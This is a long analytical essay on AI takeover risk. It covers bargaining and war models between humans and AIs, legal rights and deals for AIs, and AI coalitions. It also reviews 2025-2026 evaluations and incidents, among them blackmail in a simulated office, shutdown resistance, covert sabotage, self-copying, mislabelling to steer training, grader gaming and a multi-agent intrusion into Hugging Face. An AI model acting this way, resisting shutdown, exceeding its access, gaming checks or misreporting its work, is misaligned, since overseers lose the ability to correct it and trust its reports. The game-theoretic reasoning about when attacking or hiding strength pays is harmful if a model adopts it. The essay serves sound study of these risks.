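Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, give the example of an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. Any computing time it spends steering repair robots is time it can't spend finding primes. It might therefore offer people something, perhaps the formula for a vaccine, in exchange for maintaining its servers. The smarter it became, the more primes it would give up by doing the repairs itself, so human work could keep its value however capable the AI was.

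Comparative advantage implies that both sides can gain from trade, but not that wages will be enough to live on. Suppose a person needs 30 kilowatt-hours of energy a day, counting food, heating and shelter, and does work that an AI's robots could do for 5. An AI short of energy would offer at most 5 kilowatt-hours for the day's work. The trade would still benefit both sides if the person had another way to survive. But the AI could do better by taking the person's energy. It would gain 30 kilowatt-hours and spend 5 on having robots do the work, leaving it 25 better off than if the person had worked for nothing.

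Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an energy-limited AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power production and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope AIs will instead be short of something people don't need, such as specialised computer chips. Such an AI could offer people food and energy in trade, at little loss to itself. They add that a very powerful AI might end an energy shortage by building fusion reactors.

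The distinction between chips and energy may not last long. An AI that is short of chips has a reason to build more chip factories, which take up land, and both the factories and the chips use electricity. For people to be safe, energy would have to stay plentiful even as the AI found new uses for it, and an AI with an unlimited goal would keep finding them. People who owned power stations could live on the income from them even if their labour became worthless, but only if the AI respected their ownership when it could take the power stations instead.

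### Contracts and property for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein think current law pushes humans and AIs towards violence. The law treats an AI as its company's property. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. Threatening to punish the AI for resisting won't deter it, because it already expects the company to switch it off or reprogram it.

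They represent the situation as a game. The numbers are illustrative and show how well each side does by its own standards.

| | Humans leave the AI alone | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| The AI leaves humans alone | 3,000 each | AI 0, humans 5,000 |
| The AI attacks | AI 5,000, humans 0 | 1,000 each |

If humans leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked.

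Giving AIs a right not to be switched off would not reliably prevent a takeover. People would lose roughly what the AI gained, so the AI would have reason to expect them to withdraw the right later. A contract between humans and AIs never to attack each other wouldn't work either, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

Courts can enforce small contracts, though. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and sue if the customer didn't provide it. Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which companies already have. They would not give AIs a right to improve or copy themselves, or a general right to privacy, because those rights could make AIs more powerful or harder to assess.

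In their model, each contract is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 contracts, each side has earned 5,001, more than either could get from a single successful attack. An attack ends the trading, so a patient AI should prefer to keep trading.

A lot depends on how patient the AI is. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just mean more contracts were needed. That is true only if the discounting is very slight. If the AI values each contract at a fraction δ (delta) of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is above 5,000 only if δ is greater than 0.9994. If δ is 0.999, the series is worth only 3,000. An AI that made thousands of contracts a day could easily be patient enough, but one that expected people to have nothing to sell in a few years might not be.

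Peace also requires trust. An AI that expects humans to attack still does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Larger gains from trade can make up for more mistrust. If a lifetime of trade is worth 10,000, the AI should trade unless it thinks humans are more than 83 per cent likely to attack. If trade is worth only 5,001, a 0.1 per cent chance that humans will attack is enough to make attacking the better choice.

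Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, neither side could easily get rid of the other, which might not be true of an AI and humanity.

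Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI strong enough to win with almost no loss to itself. If the first AIs considered for rights are that powerful, they write, "We are dead either way." Rights would also make little difference to AIs that people can easily control. They would matter for AIs between these extremes, but those AIs might spend their earnings on weapons or better hardware. Salib and Goldstein reply that such AIs would attack anyway if they had no rights, so at worst, rights could delay the conflict.

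This reply relies on the game, in which an AI without rights always does better by attacking. A real AI might be unsure of winning, or dislike violence, and so keep the peace without any rights. Owning property would make peace more attractive to this AI, but would also improve its chances in a fight. Which effect is larger would depend on how well people could monitor what the AI bought.

### From conflicting goals to war

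*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, argues that companies will build AI workers that pursue long-term goals for the benefit of some people over others, and that these systems will therefore come into significant conflict with humans. The paper presents this as a challenge to the hope that AI systems' goals will keep them from destroying humanity. Permanently depriving people of control over their future counts as destroying humanity in the paper's sense.

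Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, replies that conflict does not entail destruction. Nation states also pursue long-term goals, favour some people over others and come into conflict with many. We wouldn't conclude from this alone that states will destroy humanity, and would want to hear about a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and the psychology of the people who control them. The three philosophers also appeal to the usefulness of power. Svarc answers, much as Thorstad does, that to support their conclusion they would have to show that an AI's best plan, all things considered, is to pursue power even if this destroys humanity.

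As Svarc presents it, their argument does lack that step. But *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025), by one of the three, describes a possible mechanism. It applies the bargaining model, a theory of war from political science, to humans and AIs of roughly human-level ability. War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so rational opponents should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and fighting would destroy 20 per cent of the resources. Each can expect 40 per cent from war, so both would be better off with an even split.

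The settlement can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 56 per cent of the original resources from war. Those shares add up to 112 per cent, so no division can satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between humans and AIs. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war, and there are no past wars between humans and AIs to learn from. Each side may also bluff. Many people might never consider bargaining, because they assume an AI could only be a docile tool.

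Even with perfect information, a settlement can fail because neither side can be held to its promises. This problem is severe when one side's power is growing fast. Suppose humans and an AI are dividing two years of the world's output, worth 1 each year. Humans have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war this year but only a 10 per cent chance next year. A war destroys 20 per cent of output from then on, and the winner takes the rest.

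If humans fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2, or 1.44, and the AI can expect 0.16. Both would prefer an agreement that gave humans 0.8 and the AI 0.2 in each year, for totals of 1.6 and 0.4. But next year the AI could expect 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, from a war, so it would no longer settle for 0.2. Humans can foresee that they would get at most 0.28 next year, for a total of only 1.28 even if the AI let them have everything this year. They therefore do better by attacking now, although both sides would prefer the agreement. The AI can foresee this too, which gives it a reason to strike first or to hide how strong it will become.

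Slower growth in the AI's power could make peace possible. If humans' chance of winning fell only to 70 per cent next year, the AI could expect just 0.24 from a war, so it would have reason to keep a promise that left humans up to 0.76. With this year's share as well, humans could easily do better than 1.44. Goldstein expects AI's growth to be less gradual, because new abilities can appear suddenly as developers train larger models, and AI systems may speed up their own improvement. Some of the most important bargains would also shift power. For example, accepting an off switch would make an AI weaker, and getting permission to improve itself would make it stronger.

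States have attacked early for this sort of reason, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. Goldstein suggests reducing the danger with AI by capping increases in AI capabilities and measuring them better. A cap would address the problem directly, since promises are easier to keep when the balance of power stays the same.

The theory of war applies only while each side can hurt the other. A company that can switch off a misaligned AI with almost no harm to itself has little reason to bargain with it, and a vastly superhuman AI would have equally little reason to bargain with people. Goldstein compares the second case to people stepping on anthills. A commenter on the forum post introducing his paper remarked that working out how ants might negotiate with humans is only a small part of the ants' survival problem.

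### Making deals with AI systems

Developers could try to make deals with an AI before it becomes that strong. They could satisfy those of its desires that take few resources to satisfy, as Redwood Research proposes, or pay cautious AIs to cooperate, as Forethought suggests. More ambitiously, they could promise an AI a share of future resources if it helped people make later systems safe.

How much people would have to offer an AI depends on what it wants and how far it trusts the offer. Suppose an AI has a 10 per cent chance of taking over, and expects nothing from peace without a deal or from a failed attempt. If it is 50 per cent sure that people will keep their promise, they have to promise more than 20 per cent of the value it would get from a successful takeover. For an AI whose utility is proportional to its resources, that means a fifth of the world. For the AI with the satiable goal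 described earlier, which gets nearly all it wants from a tenth of a per cent of the world's resources, about 0.0045 per cent of those resources would be enough. So a tiny share could be enough for a deal with some misaligned AIs, but others could require more than people could practically give, and developers may not know which kind they have.

The AI would have good reasons to doubt an offer from humans. Under present law it couldn't sue, and as Salib and Goldstein point out, its owners could break a promise to share its earnings whenever they liked. It also learns about the world largely from what people show it, and researchers often test models with imaginary scenarios, so it might mistake a sincere offer for another test. Paying the AI at once would help, as long as it could confirm that the payment was real and that nobody would take it back.

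People would also doubt whether the AI would keep its side of a deal. An AI hired to do safety research might deliberately do it badly, and the people checking the work might not be able to tell. It could also accept payment now and attempt a takeover later, when its chances were better. This is the same problem as in the two-year example, and a generous payment might make it worse by increasing the AI's power.

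One experiment hints at how models respond to such offers. Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition in effect offered models payment for effort, but the models wrote no better for it. If that was because they didn't believe in the sponsor, a real deal would have to overcome the same disbelief.

AIs might find it easier to make binding agreements with each other than with humans. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes agents that restrict their future choices in ways another agent can verify, perhaps through a server that both trust. A program might prove what it will do by letting another program inspect it. People can't let others inspect their minds this way, so AIs might trust one another more than they trust humans.

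### Many AIs with different goals

Barnett doubts that one AI will control everything, or that AIs will unite against people just because they are all made of silicon. He thinks a future war for control of the world would more likely be between two coalitions, each containing both humans and AIs. An AI that wants to make paperclips would have little use for a world run by an AI that wants to make staples. If it learned that the staple AI planned to take over, it would have a reason to warn people or help stop the takeover.

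The paperclip AI might instead ask for a share. Suppose ten equally powerful AIs want ten different things, and each expects 0.1 per cent of the world's resources if people stay in charge. Together they have a 50 per cent chance of taking over, and they would divide the world equally if they succeeded. Each can expect 5 per cent from joining, which is 50 times what it expects if people stay in charge. If their utility is proportional to resources and failure would leave them with nothing, they should all join, even though none cares about the others' goals.

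Such a conspiracy would be fragile if people could reward an informer. Any of the ten might betray the others for more than 5 per cent of the world, and an AI with a satiable goal might do so for a tiny fraction of that. The conspirators would also have to trust each other after they won. An AI whose power was growing faster than the others' might soon demand more than its tenth, so Goldstein's theory of war applies to them too. Verifiable agreements would make both problems easier to solve. Copies of a single model that all wanted the same outcome might largely avoid these problems, since they wouldn't care which copy took control.

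For that reason, the number of AI systems is a poor guide to how well they would check one another. *How to Count AIs* argues that AIs running companies would have strong incentives to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. An economy with millions of AI agents might therefore contain only a few independent interests. Carlsmith is more optimistic about preventing any single AI from gaining a decisive advantage (a lead in capability large enough to overcome all opposition) than about preventing AIs with different values from taking over together.

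Goldstein describes how AIs might learn to act together. They could begin with strikes against the companies that employ them, then pool money for research, and later set up their own police and taxes. He adds that they wouldn't need a government to start a war, since loosely coordinated groups could fight a guerrilla campaign, especially in a country with weak institutions. Goldstein does not estimate how likely AIs are to take any of these steps.

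Rivalry among AIs might not protect people even if it lasted. As Grunewald pointed out, humans probably often fought one another while the Neanderthals were dying out. Competing groups of AIs could each want the land and energy that people use, and a group that left those resources alone might fall behind. Barnett sees the legal system as a compromise that lets agents with different goals pursue them without hurting each other, and AIs that owned property would have reason to want it protected. But they could protect one another's property without protecting ours. Many human societies have enforced contracts among their own members while taking land from outsiders.

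## What current AI systems do when more control would help them

Since 2025, researchers have tested language models in situations where staying switched on, gaining access or influencing their own training would serve some goal. No model has attempted a takeover, but several have resisted shutdown, sabotaged work or deceived the people they worked for. This behavior in real systems gives premise 2 some support. But a model might act this way because it has a lasting goal, is trying to finish its current task, or is imitating stories about AI, and we would expect different behavior from a more capable system depending on the cause.

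### Blackmail in a simulated office

In June 2025, Anthropic published a study of what it called agentic misalignment. In the best-known scenario, a model controlled the email account of a fictional company. It read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Anthropic attributed this to deliberate strategic reasoning, not confusion, in an account that *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints. Anthropic also said it knew of no such case in real use.

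The scenario pushes a model hard towards blackmail by giving it a threat, a secret and very little time. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, warns that extreme set-ups like this can produce scheming because the model is following instructions or playing a role. A forum post, *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, also attributes the behaviour to the instructions. But some models used blackmail even when replacement was the only threat and there was no conflict over goals, and explicit warnings against causing harm didn't stop the behaviour completely.

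Newer Claude models do much better on the original test, but they may also be better at recognising it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone until researchers suppressed the patterns inside the model that represent being in a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate then rose to about 7 per cent. That is far below 96 per cent, so most of the improvement seems real, though the score of zero overstated it.

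### Shutdown in the middle of a task

At Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, Schlatter and colleagues ran a simpler test. They gave models a series of easy maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut down the model's computer. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism. The highest rate was 97 per cent, even though the instructions explicitly told the model not to interfere.

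In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro and read its reasoning. They found no sign that the model was trying to survive. It had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it judged that finishing the problems was more important. When they stated clearly that allowing the shutdown came first, the model stopped resisting.

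Rajamanoharan compares the model to a player in an escape room who finds the key to the next door, then hears a voice announce that taking it will end the game early. Most players would assume the announcement was part of the puzzle and look for a way round it. The maths problems were so easy, and the shutdown warning so sudden, that a model might reasonably conclude the warning was the real problem to solve.

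Palisade had also tried clearer instructions. The strongest instruction in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* said that allowing the shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". Resistance fell, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often resisted, so ambiguous instructions explain Gemini's behaviour better than they explain the behaviour of OpenAI's models.

The two groups disagree less than it might seem, because Palisade's researchers also think the models were mostly trying to finish the task. Like the coffee robot, the models blocked their off switch to finish a job, which is still instrumental convergence in the modest form Omohundro described. The re-analysis adds that one clear sentence was enough to override this reason in Gemini. One commenter under *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* wrote that the model recognizes that avoiding shutdown is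 useful, but doesn't find this a strong enough reason to disobey. Another commenter distinguished a model that protects itself to finish its current task from one that training has led to protect itself whenever it can. The shutdown tests are evidence only of the first kind.

Palisade's results are also weak evidence about most models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that for twelve of the thirteen models, most of the results could count against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes the claim that some systems resist shutdown in some situations, which the data support, from the claim that future systems would resist even when this led to an existential catastrophe. Resisting shutdown during a maths quiz doesn't show what a model would do if the stakes were that high.

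### Tests of sabotage in 2026

By 2026, researchers were testing whether models would secretly undermine the work or safeguards of the companies that built them. In *Gram* (2026), Google DeepMind placed Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that gave them a reason to sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 per cent of runs, and in up to 8 per cent when the AI system running the test tried harder to provoke them. WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Tests AI Controls on One Million Agent Tasks* (2026) reports that the rate fell close to zero as the simulations became more realistic.

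In one of these jobs, the model had to summarise a budget that recommended replacing it. It committed sabotage in 6.2 per cent of runs. When the researchers removed a sentence about wiping its weights, the numbers that make up the model, the rate dropped to 0.2 per cent. An AI that wanted to survive would respond to that sentence, but so would one that recognised a familiar scene from science fiction and played its part. Sabotage fell again when the researchers removed phrases that described the model as "a powerful agentic AI" in a "sandboxed environment". Neither phrase affects whether the company will replace the model, so role-playing explains this second drop and a wish to survive doesn't.

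The same team also used coding tasks from Google's real internal software in which a model could weaken a safeguard. For example, it might review an upgrade to the program that monitors models like itself for scheming. Unlike an honest model, a misaligned one would have a reason to find fault with the upgrade. The team concluded that current Gemini models "do not appear to be coherently misaligned", although prompts could lead them into sophisticated scheming.

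Lynch and colleagues searched for the worst behaviour they could find, and found further examples. In one scenario, a model worked on a research project at an AI company, where the team planned to train away another model's ability to say that it withdrew its consent. The first model had already objected, but its manager had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the project in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of these it hid what it had done. In one run it arranged for the training to change nothing, reported success, and admitted the truth only when the manager asked directly. Of the eleven other models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly, and it did so once. But each of the eleven blocked or altered the work without permission and told the team it had done so in 2 to 13 of its 20 runs.

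The researchers adjusted the scenario until it produced interesting failures, working especially with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so these rates do not estimate how often the behaviour happens in real use. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. It interfered covertly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but these are too few runs to show whether the suspicion made a difference.

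In that scenario Gemini acted on another model's behalf, but in a different one it acted on its own behalf. Its instructions were to comply gracefully if anyone shut it down. When its operator began shutting it down, it reasoned, "First, I need to back myself up", and copied its memory files to a public website. The operator told it to delete them. It removed the visible copy and secretly made another. This is the most direct example of self-preservation in the study, but Lynch and colleagues give no rate for it, and Gemini may have been imitating fiction, where a disobedient AI that copies itself to safety is a very common plot.

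### Protecting values in future models

The best-controlled experiment in the same study is about goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that still held in Gallow's model. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which a Claude model had refused, for ethical reasons, an instruction such as an order to help with mass surveillance. The models only had to say whether Claude had followed the instruction, so the right answer was always no.

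The researchers then varied what they said would happen to the labels. When they told Claude Mythos Preview that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would help train such refusals out of future models, it gave the wrong label 85.6 per cent of the time. When they said the "compliant" transcripts would serve this purpose instead, it was wrong 16.7 per cent of the time. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 74.4 and 3.3 per cent. The transcripts were identical, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference. In some of its reasoning, Opus 4.8 described the labels as training future versions of itself.

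Part of the effect came from the question's loose definition of compliance. With a stricter definition, Mythos Preview mislabelled only 6.7 per cent of cases and often refused to give any label. But when the researchers kept the loose definition and added an explicit option to decline, Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label 16.7 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 26.7 per cent of the time. These models chose to influence the training when they could have honestly declined to give a label.

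The mislabelling contrasts with Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition, in which models made no extra effort for outcomes they preferred. One possible reason is that giving a different label is easier than writing a better essay. Models from other companies mislabelled far less, between 1 and 14 per cent of the time, but the researchers had picked subjects that Claude models tend to care about. Many people would sympathise with the values the Claude models were protecting, but a model with worse values could protect its own in the same way.

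### A model that passed

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) reports that Argon, then Google's newest model, did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

The rival explanation is that Argon knew when it was in a test. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that it recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models did. At one point it wrote in its reasoning that a certain kind of sabotage would make it "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper", and that it must not do that. This gives the model a reason to behave well only when it expects its behaviour to be written up. In terms of the threshold formula, the model may have judged that it would fail and that failure would be bad. If so, its good behaviour doesn't show what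 it would do if it expected to succeed.

### Incidents that nobody designed

Incidents in ordinary work avoid some of these problems because nobody designed a scenario to provoke them. Lynch and colleagues mention one in which a volunteer who maintained open-source software rejected an autonomous agent's code. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could cause a catastrophe, keeps a public list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It has 44 cases in which agents took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. METR found 18 while measuring what models could do, took 24 from documents published by Anthropic and OpenAI, and received 2 from companies that asked to remain anonymous. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. In 25 cases the agent both exceeded its task and deceived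 someone, and in 5 it took steps that might have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent managed to disable monitoring or erase the evidence.

The list doesn't show how common such behaviour is. METR chose the most interesting of more than 100 successful attempts to cheat in its tests, and it warns that companies may have missed or withheld worse cases. Google DeepMind has run an automated monitor on about a million coding tasks. Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) reports that most of the events the monitor flagged came from agents that misunderstood the task or were too eager to complete it.

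METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents working inside AI companies in early 2026 plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. But METR thought the agents were far from able to keep one running if people made a determined effort to shut it down.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, many OpenAI agents with the narrow goal of passing a cybersecurity test cooperated without permission. They gained access far beyond the task, including to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200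 agents had communicated with each other and about 700 had joined the attack.

The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest known case of AI agents seeking access as an instrumental goal. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they aimed to fool the program that scored them. They targeted Hugging Face mainly because its systems might contain information about how that program worked. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active in the group during the main phase quickly joined in.

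The agents' behaviour towards each other is harder to explain. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do. However, agents recruiting volunteers sometimes pointed out that the others already expected to be disqualified, so they had no score left to lose. Those volunteers had as little to lose as an AI that expects to be replaced. OpenAI had also trained agents to work with other agents in some situations, so the volunteers may have treated requests from the group as instructions.

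Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in August 2026 that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Earlier cases typically involved a single agent altering a test so that it would pass. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together for days on ways to defeat the scoring and hide the evidence from it. Cotra thinks another change of this size could lead agents to try hard to maintain a hidden deployment inside an AI company, which might lead to a takeover. She expects agents to be able to set up such a deployment within about six months, though this is not a forecast of a takeover in that time.

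Christiano also thinks the incident followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would. According to the introduction to his November 2026 lectures, he thinks the main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over fully. In an interview for BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he said that this and similar incidents had done "very small-scale harms", and that much more powerful systems might do irreversible harm.

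For premise 3, those two missing elements matter more than the number of agents. Cotra's "half way" implies that wanting to defeat a scoring program and wanting to control a country are points on one scale, but nobody knows whether they are. The agents wanted to hide their cheating from an automated scorer, and the investigators saw no sign that they were trying to hide it from people. But people can also stop an agent from getting a score it hasn't earned, so an agent that learns to see the scorer as something to defeat could plausibly come to see its overseers the same way. The July agents had not done so, at least in the reasoning that the investigators saw.

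Others see only persistence at a task. In *AI #178*, Mowshowitz writes that the models "just want to complete tasks", but he still calls their behaviour severe misalignment because they used methods they knew people did not want and had actively tried to block. He also criticises OpenAI for presenting the incident largely as a failure of its infrastructure and safeguards.

### Lasting goals, scores or stories

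If models have lasting goals, such as survival or the protection of certain values, they should pursue them in many situations, including ones where nobody grades them. If they seek high scores, they will seek access and survival only as far as the current task requires, and will stop when it ends. If they imitate human writing, they will resist shutdown when the situation resembles a story in which an AI does. We could tell these explanations apart by changing one feature of a situation at a time.

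| Change to the situation | A model with a lasting goal | A model that seeks a score | A model that imitates stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is finished before the shutdown | Still resists, if survival serves its goal | Stops resisting | Resists if the scene is still dramatic |
| Misbehaving can't improve the score | Still misbehaves, if this serves its goal | Stops | Misbehaves if the role calls for it |
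| Plain wording replaces dramatic wording, with the same stakes | Little change | Little change | Misbehaves much less |
| The same opportunity comes up in unrelated kinds of work | Pursues the same aim each time | Pursues whatever earns a score | Behaves differently in different settings |

No single column fits all the evidence. The shutdown tests and the July incident look mostly like score-seeking, and the effect of dramatic wording on Gemini looks like imitation. The labelling experiment comes closest to showing a lasting goal, because the model gained nothing in the task from a wrong label and its choice depended on the consequences for later models. One model could also do all three at different times.

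An agent that is only imitating a rebellious AI can still do real damage if it has access to real systems. In a discussion of the Gemini tests, one of the researchers said that if a few phrases can trigger bad behaviour, that is in effect a misalignment problem, because people won't manage to avoid all such phrases. But a role that depends on the wording is a poor basis for a long plan, since the agent may drop it when the conversation changes. Score-seeking could support longer plans, especially if developers train agents on tasks that last for months.

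A model that recognises when it is being tested could behave well in all of these comparisons, which would make them misleading. Reading its reasoning helps only if the reasoning is honest, and training can make it less honest. Dragan and Popa describe a training run in which Google accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning about taking shortcuts. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61 per cent less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

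METR therefore wants outside investigators to have much more than transcripts after a serious incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the investigators would run the same models in similar situations, check whether the models would do something worse under other conditions, and search the training data for earlier cases. Developers could also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. The agreed scope of the July investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues also couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

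## How large an advantage superhuman AI would have

METR thought that a determined human effort could have shut down a rogue group of agents in early 2026. But people who accept premise 4, that a takeover attempt could succeed, usually expect a superhuman AI to have a lead in capability large enough to overcome all opposition. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the source of this idea, calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage.

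The size of the lead an AI would need depends on its opposition. An AI that could have defeated every army of 1950 might lose to people whose own AI systems were nearly as good. Several AI systems acting together could also take over without any one of them having such a lead. But Tarsney's result on near-absolute power applies to an AI with a decisive advantage.

### Where the advantage would come from

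A superintelligence would by definition think better than people, so the question is whether anyone can build one. MIRI sees no reason for progress to stall at the human level. The birth canal limited how large the human brain could evolve to be, but developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. In about a year, AI went from never winning a Go match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one to the best.

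Mathematics is a more recent example. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In both Go and mathematics, an AI can easily find out whether it has succeeded. But it can't practise a coup millions of times, as it can a game of Go against itself.

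Speed is a separate advantage. MIRI points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. That figure overstates the difference in thinking speed, because each step in an AI's reasoning takes an enormous number of switches. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's head Dario Amodei expects powerful AI to absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At 50 times human speed, an AI would do a year's worth of human thinking in about a week.

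Unlike a company's best engineer, a trained model can also be copied as many times as there are chips to run it. The copies may work together better than people do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that if a few companies each ran a million copies of their smartest AIs, about ten minds would decide almost everything. Anthropic has demonstrated such teamwork on a small scale with Claude Fable 5.2, which coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a working operating system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

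Copies don't automatically share a goal, though. If each one wants a high score for its own work, they may compete. Copies also have the same weaknesses, so a trick that fools one may fool them all.

Finally, an AI that is good at AI research could improve itself or its successors, which would add to all its other advantages. Much of the disagreement about decisive advantages is about how fast this improvement could happen.

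### How many copies could run

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so its owner can use the same machines afterwards to run many copies. Karnofsky imagined that an AI as capable as a person working remotely would arrive around 2036, and estimated that the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year. That many copies would be more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

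We can repeat the calculation with figures closer to those of 2026. Suppose a leading model took 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train. An H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so training would take 2.5 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 79,000 chip-years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Jack Clark quotes in his newsletter, has considered a human-level software engineer that runs on the equivalent of one H100. At one copy per chip, the chip time used for training could run 79,000 copies for a year. If each chip could run 100 copies at once, the number would be 7.9 million.

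Prices can also be used to estimate how many copies of an AI could run at once. In a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra typically worked for 15.4 hours at a cost of $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). That is about $11 an hour, so $1 billion would keep about 10,500 copies running for a year.

| Assumption | Copies that could run for a year |
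|---|---|
| Karnofsky's estimate for about 2036 | Several hundred million |
| 10²⁷ operations, 100 copies per chip | 7.9 million |
| 10²⁷ operations, one copy per chip | 79,000 |
| $1 billion at the 2026 price | 10,500 |

At one copy per chip, a training run would have to be nearly 4,000 times larger to support 300 million copies. But each copy could do more work than one person. If 79,000 copies thought ten times as fast as people and never slept, they could do as much purely mental work as nearly 4 million full-time employees.

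That workforce would be formidable, but it would not outnumber humanity. Karnofsky's argument from numbers alone therefore works only with much more hardware or much more efficient software than in this example. He expects the AIs to help supply both by earning money to rent more computers and finding ways to run more copies on each.

### Does intelligence bring power?

Humans decide the fate of gorillas, although gorillas are much stronger. Karnofsky repeats Bostrom's list of ways an AI could likewise use its intelligence to gain power: hacking, manipulating people, making money, planning, designing weapons and building better AI.

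The comparison with animals leaves out how long humans took to gain their advantage. A person alone in a forest has little power over gorillas. Humans came to dominate other species by sharing knowledge and adding to it over thousands of generations. An AI would start with most of that knowledge, which makes the comparison more worrying. On the other hand, people build AIs and can study their internals and control their electricity supply, at least to begin with. Gorillas never had comparable power over humans.

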